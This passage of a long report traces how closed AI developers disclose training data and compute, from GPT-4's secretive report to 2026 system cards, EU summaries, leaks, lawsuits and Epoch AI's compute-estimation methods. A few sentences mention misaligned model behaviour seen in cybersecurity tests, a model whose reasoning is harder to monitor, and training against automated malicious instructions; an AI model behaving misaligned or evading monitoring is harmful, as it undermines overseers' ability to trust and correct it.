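In both interviews, Sutskever talked mostly about open-sourcing, which means releasing a model for others to run and modify, rather than about the details missing from the report. Knowing GPT-4's parameter count or the names of its data sources would not let anyone run it. His examples of future harm, such as an AI that could set up and operate a biological laboratory by itself, are relevant to releasing models. They are relevant to the report's omissions only to the extent that the missing details would help someone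 else build a comparable model.

He did connect the two when Vincent asked about data. He replied that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI kept it private for much the same reason it kept the number of parameters private.

### Complaints about science

Many critics objected less to the secrecy than to the report being presented as research. William Falcon, chief executive of Lightning AI and creator of the programming tool PyTorch Lightning, told VentureBeat that OpenAI had every right to stop others copying its model. But he accused it of "masquerading as research" by writing more than 90 pages in the style of a research paper while describing "literally nothing". Readers know to be sceptical when a company advertises its product as faster, but researchers who claim a better result normally provide a way to check it.

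Others also criticized the report. In Vice's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy*, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, called the label "technical report" misleading. Prithviraj Ammanabrolu of the non-profit Allen Institute for AI wrote that GPT-4 was a product, not science. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, said it was hard to rely on results she couldn't verify or replicate. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus complained in Communications of the ACM of "substituting press releases for science".

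Outsiders could run their own tests on GPT-4, so Falcon went too far in saying that there was no way to validate the results. OpenAI released Evals, its software for testing models, and anyone with access to GPT-4 could ask it questions and score the answers. At first, IEEE Spectrum reported, access was limited to paying ChatGPT subscribers and developers who signed up for it. For the standard academic benchmarks, OpenAI had tested the model as it was before RLHF, not the version it offered to the public, so outsiders couldn't reproduce those published scores exactly. They also couldn't explain what had produced the scores.

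Falcon also remembered earlier reports as better than they were. He said Google had kept models private but always wrote papers others could replicate, yet nobody outside its sister company DeepMind could have rebuilt Gopher's training text. Reports like Gopher's did at least give model sizes and token counts, which other researchers could use to compare models, as they could not with GPT-4.

In April, the language researcher Anna Rogers addressed the problem closed models create for research comparisons. Researchers usually show that a new method works by comparing it with the strongest existing model, known as the baseline. If that model is closed and outperforms their method, they can't tell whether the reason is a better design, more data or prior exposure to the test. Willison, in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*, quotes her proposed rule that nobody should have to compare their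 work with a model that isn't open and reasonably reproducible. The rule would protect researchers from having to treat an undocumented product as a scientific standard, though it would not force OpenAI to disclose anything.

### Complaints about accountability

Other critics were concerned about the people GPT-4 might affect. Ben Schmidt, vice president of information design at Nomic AI, which makes visual maps of large datasets, was among the first to point out the paragraph on omissions. In *Calling it shut on OpenAI*, Schmidt (2023) argued that training data shapes what a model produces, so people need to know the data's biases before they can decide where not to use the model. In comments to Vincent, he compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car that might never have encountered snow, because its makers may have left gaps that outsiders cannot locate.

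Schmidt also distrusted OpenAI's judgement about data, because the company had relied on Reddit upvotes to choose the web pages used to train GPT-2. Nomic had mapped a public recreation of that dataset, and Schmidt said awful material was easy to find there. He could make this criticism because OpenAI had described how it selected GPT-2's data. It did not do so for GPT-4, so nobody could check for a similar problem.

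He exaggerated a little in claiming that OpenAI disclosed nothing about the contents of the training set, since the appendices and system card contain scattered facts about it. None of them would help with the study of bias he had in mind, though. Researchers can also look for bias by testing a model's answers, as OpenAI's own experts did, but testing only reveals problems that somebody thinks to test for.

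Falcon also asked, in VentureBeat, how outside researchers could suggest a fix when GPT-4 went wrong if they didn't know how OpenAI had built it. He compared the company to a bank outside the reach of its regulator and feared that start-ups would follow its example. But he disagreed with Schmidt about data. Falcon thought companies should protect it and worry less about keeping their models closed. OpenAI could have resolved much of Falcon's complaint by publishing its methods, but that would not have resolved Schmidt's.

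Luccioni, who was concerned about workers and the environment, told Vice that OpenAI should have disclosed the hours worked by human evaluators and annotators and the emissions from training. Outsiders could begin to estimate GPT-3's energy use from its published compute, but OpenAI withheld the compute figure for GPT-4. OpenAI included a footnote saying that annotators could opt out of unpleasant tasks and received a market wage, but it didn't give their hours, rate of pay or employers.

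Some critics also suspected a legal motive, because anyone suing over copyright has to show what the developer copied. Vice pointed to Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on a public dataset, LAION-5B. Artists could search that dataset for their own pictures, and some had sued the generator's developer, Stability AI. Schmidt found it hard to believe that competition and safety were OpenAI's only reasons for withholding its data, because doing so also made such a lawsuit harder to bring.

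No document from March 2023 establishes that OpenAI withheld details of its training data to avoid legal risk. When Vincent asked about this, Sutskever answered that training data is technology, and he didn't reply when asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in the training set. The company had also declined to identify the books used to train GPT-3 in 2020, before the lawsuits against image generators. The secrecy may therefore have had nothing to do with those lawsuits, or OpenAI may have seen the legal risk early. Whatever the motive, authors and publishers could not tell from the report whether GPT-4 had been trained on their work.

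Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, objected to OpenAI making the decision alone. She told Vincent that the company had good reasons for withholding details, but that concerns about the centralisation of power were valid too. She wanted agreed rules and a larger role for independent third parties in examining risks. OpenAI's promise to consult third parties falls well short of this proposal, because OpenAI would choose the advisers and could ignore their advice.

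### Complaints about the company's name

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit organisation that encouraged its researchers to share papers and code. By 2023, it had investors whose profits were capped and a close partnership with Microsoft. VentureBeat reported that David Picard, an AI researcher at the École des Ponts ParisTech, asked the company on Twitter to change its name. He called it an insult to release such a report under the word "open". Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left the board in 2018, wrote that he had chosen the name because OpenAI was meant to be open source and a counterweight to Google. Fortune (2023) quotes his complaint that it had become a closed-source company "effectively controlled by Microsoft".

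These critics were accusing OpenAI of breaking its word. Their complaint would stand even if the missing details were scientifically useless, and OpenAI could settle Picard's version of it by changing its name, without disclosing anything more about GPT-4. Sutskever answered this complaint differently from the way he answered on competition. He told Vincent that OpenAI had been mistaken, rather than forced to compromise on a good principle: "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that if AI was going to become extremely powerful, open-sourcing it had been a bad idea from the start.

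The change had also begun well before GPT-4, as the delayed release of GPT-2 and the missing report for GPT-3.5 show.

### Those who defended the secrecy

Some observers thought OpenAI had behaved as any company would. One data scientist, unnamed in Virtualization & Cloud Review (2023), found the decision understandable because so much money was at stake and the technology could affect so many lives. Analytics India Magazine's *Stop Questioning OpenAI’s Open-Source Policy* defended the company and repeated Sutskever's argument about very powerful AI. Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, agreed that the motive was commercial but did not think this justified the decision. In a tweet quoted by Vice, he wrote that OpenAI was doing nothing that others with the same resources couldn't do and was "just protecting their place in the market".

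A more unusual defence came from some people who worry that AI development is moving too fast to be safe. In online discussions that week, they welcomed the secrecy because it might slow down imitators and encourage other developers to disclose less. On this view, OpenAI's commercial motive didn't matter much, because withholding details to protect its lead would also make it harder for rivals to catch up.

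The supporters disagreed about how long the secrecy would last. Some expected the main facts to leak, or outsiders to infer them, within weeks or months. Unconfirmed figures did circulate later. Others replied that an informed guess is much less useful than knowing. Readers could suspect, for instance, that OpenAI had tuned a small model's settings and transferred them to a large one using a published technique, since the report cites a paper on it. But a small mistake in applying such a technique can become very expensive when a developer increases its compute ten-thousandfold, and few companies would risk a billion dollars on a guess. Exact formulas and records of failed experiments might have saved a new competitor months or years.

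## What closed developers' documents have said since GPT-4, 2023 to 2026

Within two months, Google followed OpenAI in withholding its model's size and architecture. It said so in the technical report of about 90 pages that it released with PaLM 2 in May 2023. A year earlier, it had published the original PaLM's size, number of training tokens and number of chips. This time, it said only that the largest PaLM 2 model was significantly smaller than the largest PaLM and took more compute to train. It named the chip, the TPU v4, but not the number used, and listed the training data by type: web documents, books, code, mathematics and conversations.

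Google disclosed more about its small test runs for PaLM 2 than OpenAI had about those for GPT-4. OpenAI gave the compute of its runs only as fractions of GPT-4's, while Google gave absolute figures, from 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP, and the model sizes that worked best. Other researchers could use Google's results, but they couldn't work out PaLM 2's training compute from them.

Google's December 2023 report on Gemini 1.0 gave parameter counts only for the two smallest versions, which were meant for phones (1.8 billion and 3.25 billion). Google said it had trained the largest version on a "large fleet" of TPU v4 chips in several data centres, and had chosen the number of training tokens using the method in the Chinchilla paper. Readers could therefore have estimated the largest version's size from its token count, or vice versa, but Google disclosed neither.

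Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, published in July 2023, listed the training data as public internet data, licensed datasets, and data from crowd workers and from users who had chosen to share it. The data ended in early 2023, and about 10% of it was not in English. In the Claude 3 model card, published in March 2024, Anthropic added that it trained on hardware from Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses and had not used customers' prompts or Claude's answers to them. It also said that its web crawler, the program that collects pages, obeyed robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists what crawlers should leave alone. Neither card gave a parameter count or a compute figure.

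Google's reports from this period disclosed less than its earlier ones. Anthropic's model cards did not mark a similar change, because Anthropic had never published Claude's size. Google may have been copying OpenAI, but both Google and OpenAI also had a new reason for secrecy after ChatGPT showed in late 2022 how much money such models might make.

### OpenAI after GPT-4

Afridi and colleagues found that OpenAI's documentation of its later closed models varied, with system cards for GPT-4o and GPT-5 but mostly announcements and product pages for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.1. They also noticed that it had become harder to tell what a document was describing. OpenAI presented GPT-5 as a system made up of a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them, so a parameter count for "GPT-5" would mean little unless OpenAI said which model it meant.

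The passage on training data in OpenAI's system cards was short to begin with and has become shorter. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, listed information from the public internet, information obtained through partnerships, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provided or generated. The GPT-5.6 card still followed the words "diverse datasets" with a list. By September 2026, in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI had dropped the list.

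The Astra card's section on data and training has three short paragraphs. The first is a single sentence saying that OpenAI used "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. The second explains in general terms that reinforcement learning teaches the company's models to reason before answering. The third is a note about comparing test scores with those of older models. None mentions the data's sources, amount or cut-off date, or the chips or compute used.

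Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI credits some of Astra's better behaviour to changes in "the composition of our pre-training data", but it does not describe those changes in the section on data. OpenAI revised the card on three days in September, but none of the logged changes was to that section.

OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) again has one heading for data and training among dozens on risks and safeguards. The wording seems to have changed little. The Polish news site Geekweek mentions the same filtering of personal information and the same account of reinforcement learning in *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest*, its article on the version for ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

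### The other Astra document

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the model's training data more fully than the system card does. OpenAI published the seven-page form because EU law requires one. The form is dated the day before the model's release, so OpenAI already had the fuller description when it published the system card.

Developers report the amount of data on the form in broad bands. OpenAI ticked the top band for each type: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than 1 billion images, and more than 1 million hours each of audio and video. The top bands have no upper limit, so the text could amount to 11 trillion tokens or 100 trillion.

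The descriptions of sources vary in quality. OpenAI names one public dataset, Common Crawl. It also says it bought or otherwise obtained private datasets from third parties, but doesn't identify them. The form asks for the most relevant domain names the company crawled, but OpenAI lists only types of site, such as patent repositories and document-hosting services. When asked whether it had licensing agreements with rightsholders, OpenAI chose "Other" rather than "Yes" or "No", and explained that its partnerships can include access to archives as well as the right to show a partner's content to users.

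The form gives more detail about synthetic data, which is text or other material generated by AI models. OpenAI names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the models it used to generate this data. It also says that experienced professionals helped create examples of the tasks they do in their jobs.

OpenAI answered "No" when asked whether it had trained Astra on people's interactions with the model itself, which had not yet been released. It answered "Yes" when asked about its other products, and named ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool. The training data can therefore include people's conversations, depending on their settings and whether they have opted out.

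OpenAI says its crawler, GPTBot, is designed to obey robots.txt and not to get around paywalls or CAPTCHAs. The company gives the collection period as roughly March 2013 to May 2026. OpenAI didn't exist until 2015, so either someone else collected the oldest material or the dates refer to when the pages first appeared, but the company doesn't explain which.

The end date of the data also differs between documents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a documentation page for programmers, gives a knowledge cut-off of 30 April 2026. According to the EU form, crawling continued into May and OpenAI collected some data as late as 6 August, four weeks before release. These dates can all be right, because a knowledge cut-off describes how recent the model's general knowledge is, and the later data may have come from contractors or users and gone into post-training.

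The difference matters when OpenAI reports test results. OpenAI's launch post reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have come across those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second version from flaws of June to August 2026, on which Astra scored 39.0%. Astra could still have seen a few of the earlier flaws in this version, because data collection continued until August, although the web crawl had already ended. The April cut-off alone would suggest that all of them were new to the model. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, so the lower score doesn't prove that Astra had memorised the older ones.

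OpenAI is much more exact about what customers buy. The documentation page states that Astra can handle 1,050,000 tokens at a time, of which at most 922,000 can be input.

### Anthropic, Google and xAI

Anthropic's current passage on training data is a little more informative than OpenAI's. In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, Anthropic describes a "proprietary mix" of public internet data, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It says it removed duplicates and filtered the data with classifiers, and it names its crawler, ClaudeBot.

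Anthropic's position on customer data has changed since Claude 3. According to *Claude Opus 4.5*, blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of the November 2025 system card, the training data by then included data from users who had opted in. Anthropic's crawler still obeyed robots.txt and avoided pages that required a password or a CAPTCHA.

Little has changed since. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In his review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz wrote one sentence about the training section, saying that it had no meaningful differences from previous versions. Readers therefore can't learn from that section why the new models improved on the earlier ones.

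Google has disclosed different details in different documents. In its June 2025 technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models, it said it had used multiple pods of 8,960 TPU v5p chips each, spread over more than one data centre. That means at least 17,920 chips, but Google didn't say how many pods it had used or for how long. The November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro is shorter and mentions TPUs without giving a number, but it lists more categories of data, including data from people who use Google's products.

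xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a card for Grok 4 in August 2025. Its account of the pretraining data lists public internet data, data that third parties produced for xAI, data from users or contractors, and data that the company generated itself.

The table brings these documents together. Google and xAI have both released newer models since the cards shown here.

| Document | Data | Crawler | Customer data | Chips, duration and compute |
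|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra system card, section on training (September 2026) | "Diverse datasets" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| GPT-6 Astra EU summary (September 2026) | Common Crawl, other sources by type, over 10 trillion text tokens | GPTBot, designed to obey robots.txt | ChatGPT and Codex, subject to settings and opt-outs | Not mentioned |
| Claude cards (November 2025 and June 2026) | Public web, public and private datasets, synthetic data | ClaudeBot, obeys robots.txt | Users who opt in | No figures |
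| Gemini 3 Pro model card (November 2025) | Public datasets, crawled, licensed and synthetic data | Obeys robots.txt | Users of Google products | TPUs, no figures |
| Grok 4 model card (August 2025) | Public web, third-party and internally generated data | Not mentioned | Users are a listed source | Not mentioned |

Every developer in the table lists categories of training data, but none gives the share that came from each. None gives a training duration or a compute figure, and the only hardware entry is the name of a chip family. Readers therefore can't use either standard formula to estimate the compute for any of these models.

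### Long cards with short accounts of training

System cards have grown much longer. The card for Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026, has 232 pages, according to the blog kingjinsight. Pages 10 to 13 cover training data, crowd workers and the decision to release the model. The next section, on catastrophic risks, runs from page 13 to page 47. The card for Claude Opus 5 covers training data, crowd workers and Anthropic's usage policy all on page 10.

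OpenAI also gives little space to data and training in its cards. In the PDF of the Astra card, the section on data and training starts on page 6 and the next section starts on page 7, while the tests and risk assessments continue past page 71. In the GPT-5.6 card, the training section and the one after it both start on page 5.

OpenAI's 98-page GPT-4 report, published in March 2023, covered training in two paragraphs. Since then, closed developers' documents have changed mostly because their sections on other subjects have grown, though a few training items have also disappeared. For example, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, had a heading for carbon footprint, but the contents list published with Opus 4.5 six months later has no such heading among its training items.

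Two academic studies describe the same shift at OpenAI. In a 2024 study, Zhihan Xu and Eni Mustafaraj rated the company's reports and usage policies, from the first GPT model in 2018 to GPT-4, on nine dimensions of transparency. They found that OpenAI had become clearer about its models' limitations and uses but more opaque about how it developed them. Afridi and colleagues extended the account to the GPT-5 family and found that OpenAI shared less detail for research as its models came into wider use. Their narrative review has no scoring scheme, so it is weaker evidence of how much has changed, but it avoids the common mistake of filling gaps with unverified estimates.

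The new material is often candid. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" after incidents during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI disclosed that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Developers have less incentive to publish such findings than to publish a parameter count, but the findings may be more useful to readers deciding whether to trust a model with sensitive work.

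The long chapters on safety also contain facts about training that the section on training leaves out. OpenAI says in the Astra card that it used an automated attacker to generate malicious instructions and trained the model to resist them, and that it built protections for users under 18 into post-training. It also addresses train-test overlap for one group of safety tests, in which half of the hostile prompts came from an attacker that it had not used to produce training data. OpenAI describes this post-training for safety, a small part of what went into the model, in more detail than all of pretraining.

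A likely reason for the imbalance is that the cards now record the decision to release a model. OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised to test their models for certain dangers before release, and they use the cards to show that they did, but neither has promised to disclose the number of training tokens.

### Late and missing documents

A system card published weeks after a release does little to help people decide whether to adopt the model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. It was still an important product, which Afridi and colleagues describe as marking OpenAI's shift from selling an assistant to selling a component developers could build their own software on. Meta released Llama 4 the same month without a full technical report.

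The best-known delay was Google's. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published the first model card about three weeks later. The card was only a few pages long. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking safety commitments that it and other companies had made at a 2024 international summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

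The disagreement was partly about what counts as a release. If an experimental version doesn't count, a company can give a model to a very large number of people before it owes them any documents. The lawmakers were concerned with safety testing, though, and would have learned little about Google's data or compute from a model card published on time.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and its card about six weeks later. The longest of these gaps involves an EU summary. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, but OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, more than seven months later. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated the day before that. Companies have been quicker with newer models. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is dated 23 July 2026, around the time of the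 model's release, and OpenAI had Astra's ready a day early.

Some models have no card because their developers use them but don't release them. In his review of Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz discusses a report by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, on how much Anthropic's models speed up the company's own research. METR numbers the models, and its Model 4 is one that Anthropic calls only an "internal model" in the card. Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3, but METR tested an early version that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Even a careful outside report can therefore describe a different model from the one in the public card.

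### What comes out elsewhere

OpenAI told reporters that Astra was its largest training run so far and had used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The GPU count does not appear in the section of the card where a reader would look for it. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, named the type of chip in a post on X.

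Such facts are easily garbled. Jensen Huang wrote that OpenAI had used "~100K+ Nvidia Grace Blackwell NVLink72". PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* gives the right number of GPUs in its headline but calls them server racks in the text. Each of these racks holds 72 GPUs, so 100,000 racks would contain 7.2 million. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, cleared up the ambiguity by telling the newsletter Stratechery that this was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs.

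This is about as informative as disclosure by remark gets, because OpenAI named the model and the site and gave an approximate number of chips, and the supplier confirmed it. The compute is still unknown because OpenAI didn't say how long the run took, whether all the chips worked on it throughout, or whether the chip count applies to pretraining, reinforcement learning or both.

xAI made a similar statement when it launched Grok 4, saying that it had used Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 GPUs, for reinforcement learning. It named the stage, which OpenAI did not do for Astra. But the number describes the cluster, and Grok 4 may not have needed all of it.

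Executives are usually vague about training costs. At an event in April 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was asked whether training GPT-4 had cost $100 million, and he said it had cost more than that. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but declined to be more precise. Neither said exactly what the cost covered. Amodei was writing about DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor that had attracted attention for its low training costs, so he had a reason to point out that Anthropic's were modest too.

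Announcements about data centres give figures for whole installations. Amazon said in October 2025 that Project Rainier, which it built for Anthropic, had nearly 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Anthropic can divide those chips among several training runs, experiments and serving customers, so the figure doesn't show how many were used to train any particular Claude model.

Leaks can be more specific. A week after PaLM 2 launched, CNBC reported from internal Google documents that the model had 340 billion parameters and had been trained on 3.6 trillion tokens. If training compute is estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens, those numbers imply 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about three times the figure for PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and 780 billion training tokens. Google never confirmed the leak, but it is more believable because it fits what the company had said publicly about PaLM 2's size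 and compute.

Lawsuits have produced the firmest evidence about data, because a court can make a company hand over its records. Court filings unsealed in May 2024, four years after GPT-3's release, showed that OpenAI had deleted Books1 and Books2, the unidentified collections in the GPT-3 paper. Lawyers for the authors suing OpenAI said the two had probably contained more than 100,000 published books.

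In June 2025, the judge in a lawsuit against Anthropic found that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, and had bought and scanned millions of printed ones. Anthropic kept them in a central library and used parts of it for training. The ruling doesn't list the books used for each version of Claude. It covers only the material in dispute, so it doesn't show the proportion of books to web pages or code.

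Share prospectuses may become another source. On 17 November 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* reported that Anthropic was days away from its stock-market debut and that OpenAI had put off its listing until 2027. Companies that sell shares to the public have to describe their spending and main suppliers, but they normally report spending for the whole business. Investors may therefore learn what Anthropic pays for computing in a year, but not what it cost to train Mythos 5.2.

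## Reconstructing undisclosed training compute from outside

The most detailed figures for GPT-4's training come from a leak that OpenAI has not confirmed. In July 2023, four months after the model's release, Patel and Wong described its design, data and hardware in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (2023), an article for subscribers to SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about the chip industry. SemiAnalysis said only that the information came "from many sources". The details soon reached Twitter, as The Decoder reported in *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), and the GitHub user ykk648 (2023) reposted much of the article under its original title.

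### The GPT-4 leak, worked both ways

According to ykk648's copy, Patel and Wong gave these figures, all unconfirmed:

- About 1.8 trillion parameters in 16 experts and a shared part. Two experts work on each token, so about 280 billion parameters are active.
- About 13 trillion training tokens, counting repeats.
- About 25,000 NVIDIA A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, at 32% to 36% utilisation.
- 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP in total, costing about $63 million at $1 per chip-hour.

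An A100 has a peak speed of 312 × 10^12 FLOP per second in the number format that developers usually trained with at the time. Taking the middle of each range, 34% utilisation and 95 days (8.2 million seconds), the hardware method gives

25,000 × 312 × 10^12 × 0.34 × 8.2 × 10^6 ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The ends of the ranges give 1.9 × 10^25 and 2.4 × 10^25. Counting operations from the active parameters and the tokens gives

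6 × 2.8 × 10^11 × 1.3 × 10^13 ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The two results agree, but this isn't independent confirmation because every input comes from the same leak. At peak speed, 25,000 A100s could perform 6.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days and 6.7 × 10^25 in 100 days. Dividing the total from the operation count by these figures gives 36% and 32%, the utilisation range in the article. Patel and Wong may have calculated the utilisation this way rather than hearing it from a source, in which case the hardware method was bound to give the same total as the operation count.

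Llama 2 is a better test of the two methods because Meta published both its chip-hours and its token count. For the 70-billion-parameter version, Epoch AI multiplied 1.72 million A100-hours by the chip's peak speed and a round 40% utilisation, and got 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The operation count gives 8.4 × 10^23, about 9% more.

The leaked figures also contain two small inconsistencies, neither of which changes the training compute total. At $1 per chip-hour, $63 million pays for 105 days on 25,000 chips, slightly longer than the stated run. Patel and Wong wrote that generating one token with GPT-4 takes 560 teraFLOP, but two operations for each of 280 billion parameters come to 0.56 teraFLOP.

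Sam Altman said GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Patel and Wong's estimate is lower, but both figures could be right because they priced only the chips for the final run and left out failed runs, experiments, data and staff.

An earlier rumour gave GPT-4 a similar size. In June 2023 George Hotz, founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, described it as eight linked models of 220 billion parameters each, 1.76 trillion in total. The Decoder quoted Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the programming tool PyTorch, as replying that he "might have heard the same". Chintala guessed that people in the field were sharing such information privately. Hotz and SemiAnalysis may therefore have heard versions of the same story, so the rumour adds little support for the SemiAnalysis estimate.

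### How Epoch AI fills the gaps

Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps a public database of more than 3,700 AI models, and its guide to the database, *Estimation*, explains where the compute figures come from. If a developer states the total, Epoch uses it. Otherwise, Epoch prefers to estimate the number of operations from the model's parameters and training tokens, because estimating from hardware usually requires a guess about utilisation. When neither method is possible, it infers compute from benchmark scores and whatever is known about the developer's chips.

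In June 2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had taken at least 10^25 FLOP to train, a level that also appears in EU law. The table groups them by the main evidence in each entry.

| Main evidence | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Total stated by the developer | 1 | Inflection-2 |
| Parameters and tokens | 7 | Llama 3.1 405B, Doubao-pro |
| Hardware and training time | 3 | GPT-4, Grok-2, Grok-3 |
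| Training cost | 2 | Mistral Large, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Benchmark scores | 7 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 |
| Comparison with another model | 3 | Inflection-2.5, Claude Opus 4 |
| A mixture of these | 2 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Mistral Large 2 |
| No figure, but probably above the level | 8 | o1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made 19 of the 33 models, and Epoch AI labelled none of those 19 estimates "high-precision". It gave that label to its estimates for nine models from other developers, including Grok-2 and Grok-3, for which xAI and Elon Musk had disclosed enough about the hardware and training time. Epoch describes Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data with an estimate above 10^26 FLOP.

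The database has its own confidence labels, each with a 90% range:

- "Confident" means within a factor of 3. It covers stated totals, and hardware estimates in which only the utilisation is missing.
- "Likely" means within a factor of 10. Epoch's example is a medical model, MedBERT, whose developers gave the chip and the training time but not the number format, which could change the answer fourfold.
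- "Speculative" means within a factor of about 31.

Epoch AI gives its GPT-4 estimate as an example of a speculative one, because the training time and hardware come from second-hand reporting. It estimates 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range of 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26. The lower end is only about twice GPT-3's compute, which is hard to believe given how much better GPT-4 performed. Epoch AI bases each label on the least certain of three values (compute, parameters and dataset size), so the compute figure may be more reliable than the label suggests.

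### Inferring compute from test scores

Models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks, so Epoch estimates a closed model's compute from its scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute is known, and reads off the compute that matches the closed model's score. It then takes the median of these estimates across all available benchmarks.

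Estimating compute from benchmark scores is difficult because developers keep learning to get better scores from the same compute. Epoch AI tried to allow for this by fitting its curves relating scores to compute only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It then tested the method by leaving out models whose compute it knew and estimating each one's compute from the others.

| Model left out | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate from scores (FLOP) |
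|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 |

Across all the models tested, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. That is accurate enough to distinguish a model of GPT-4's scale from one a hundred times larger, but not to rank two competing models released in the same year.

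The error may be larger for models with undisclosed compute, where the estimates matter most. Epoch could run this test only on models with known compute, which were mostly open-weight. If OpenAI or Anthropic trains more efficiently than Meta and Alibaba do, the method will overestimate the compute of their models, as it did for DeepSeek-V2, and Epoch can't detect this by testing open-weight models. For this reason, Epoch declined to use scores for Gemini 2.0 Pro. It expected the model's true compute to be lower than the scores implied because the model came out later than the others.

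Researchers who use estimates made this way to show that more compute produces better scores will partly be finding the assumption Epoch AI used to make them. Epoch advises leaving these estimates out of such studies and marks them in the database so that researchers can exclude them.

### Costs, comparisons and later checks

Estimates of training compute based on developers' remarks about cost have wide ranges. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, from which Epoch AI estimated between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. Its point estimate, 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, is roughly the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI estimated Mistral Large's compute from a known training cost and the prices of Scaleway, a French cloud company.

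A model's reported cost can also be used to check an estimate of its training compute. Epoch used benchmark scores to estimate that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. On H100 chips rented at $2 an hour and running at 40% utilisation, that would cost about $51 million, which is consistent with Dario Amodei's statement that the model had cost a few tens of millions. Half as much compute would also be consistent with his statement, so the check rules out only large errors.

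Comparisons between companies can become circular. Inflection AI, an American start-up, said it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute. Using Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, that comes to 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than the 1.0 × 10^25 Inflection had reported for the older, weaker Inflection-2. Epoch assumed that Inflection-2.5 took at least as much compute as Inflection-2, so it recorded 1.0 × 10^25. If that assumption and the 40% figure are both right, GPT-4 took at least 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. But Inflection must have used some figure for GPT-4's compute to calculate the 40%, and that figure could have come from the leak.

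OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025, and estimates of its training compute can differ widely depending on the evidence. Epoch used benchmark scores to estimate 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about three times its figure for GPT-4. A page of notes titled *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, saying that the company had needed more than one cluster and was "aiming for another 10x jump". He didn't say what would increase tenfold. If he meant compute, GPT-4.5 took about 2 × 10^26 FLOP and Epoch's estimate is too low by a factor of three, which is within the method's error range.

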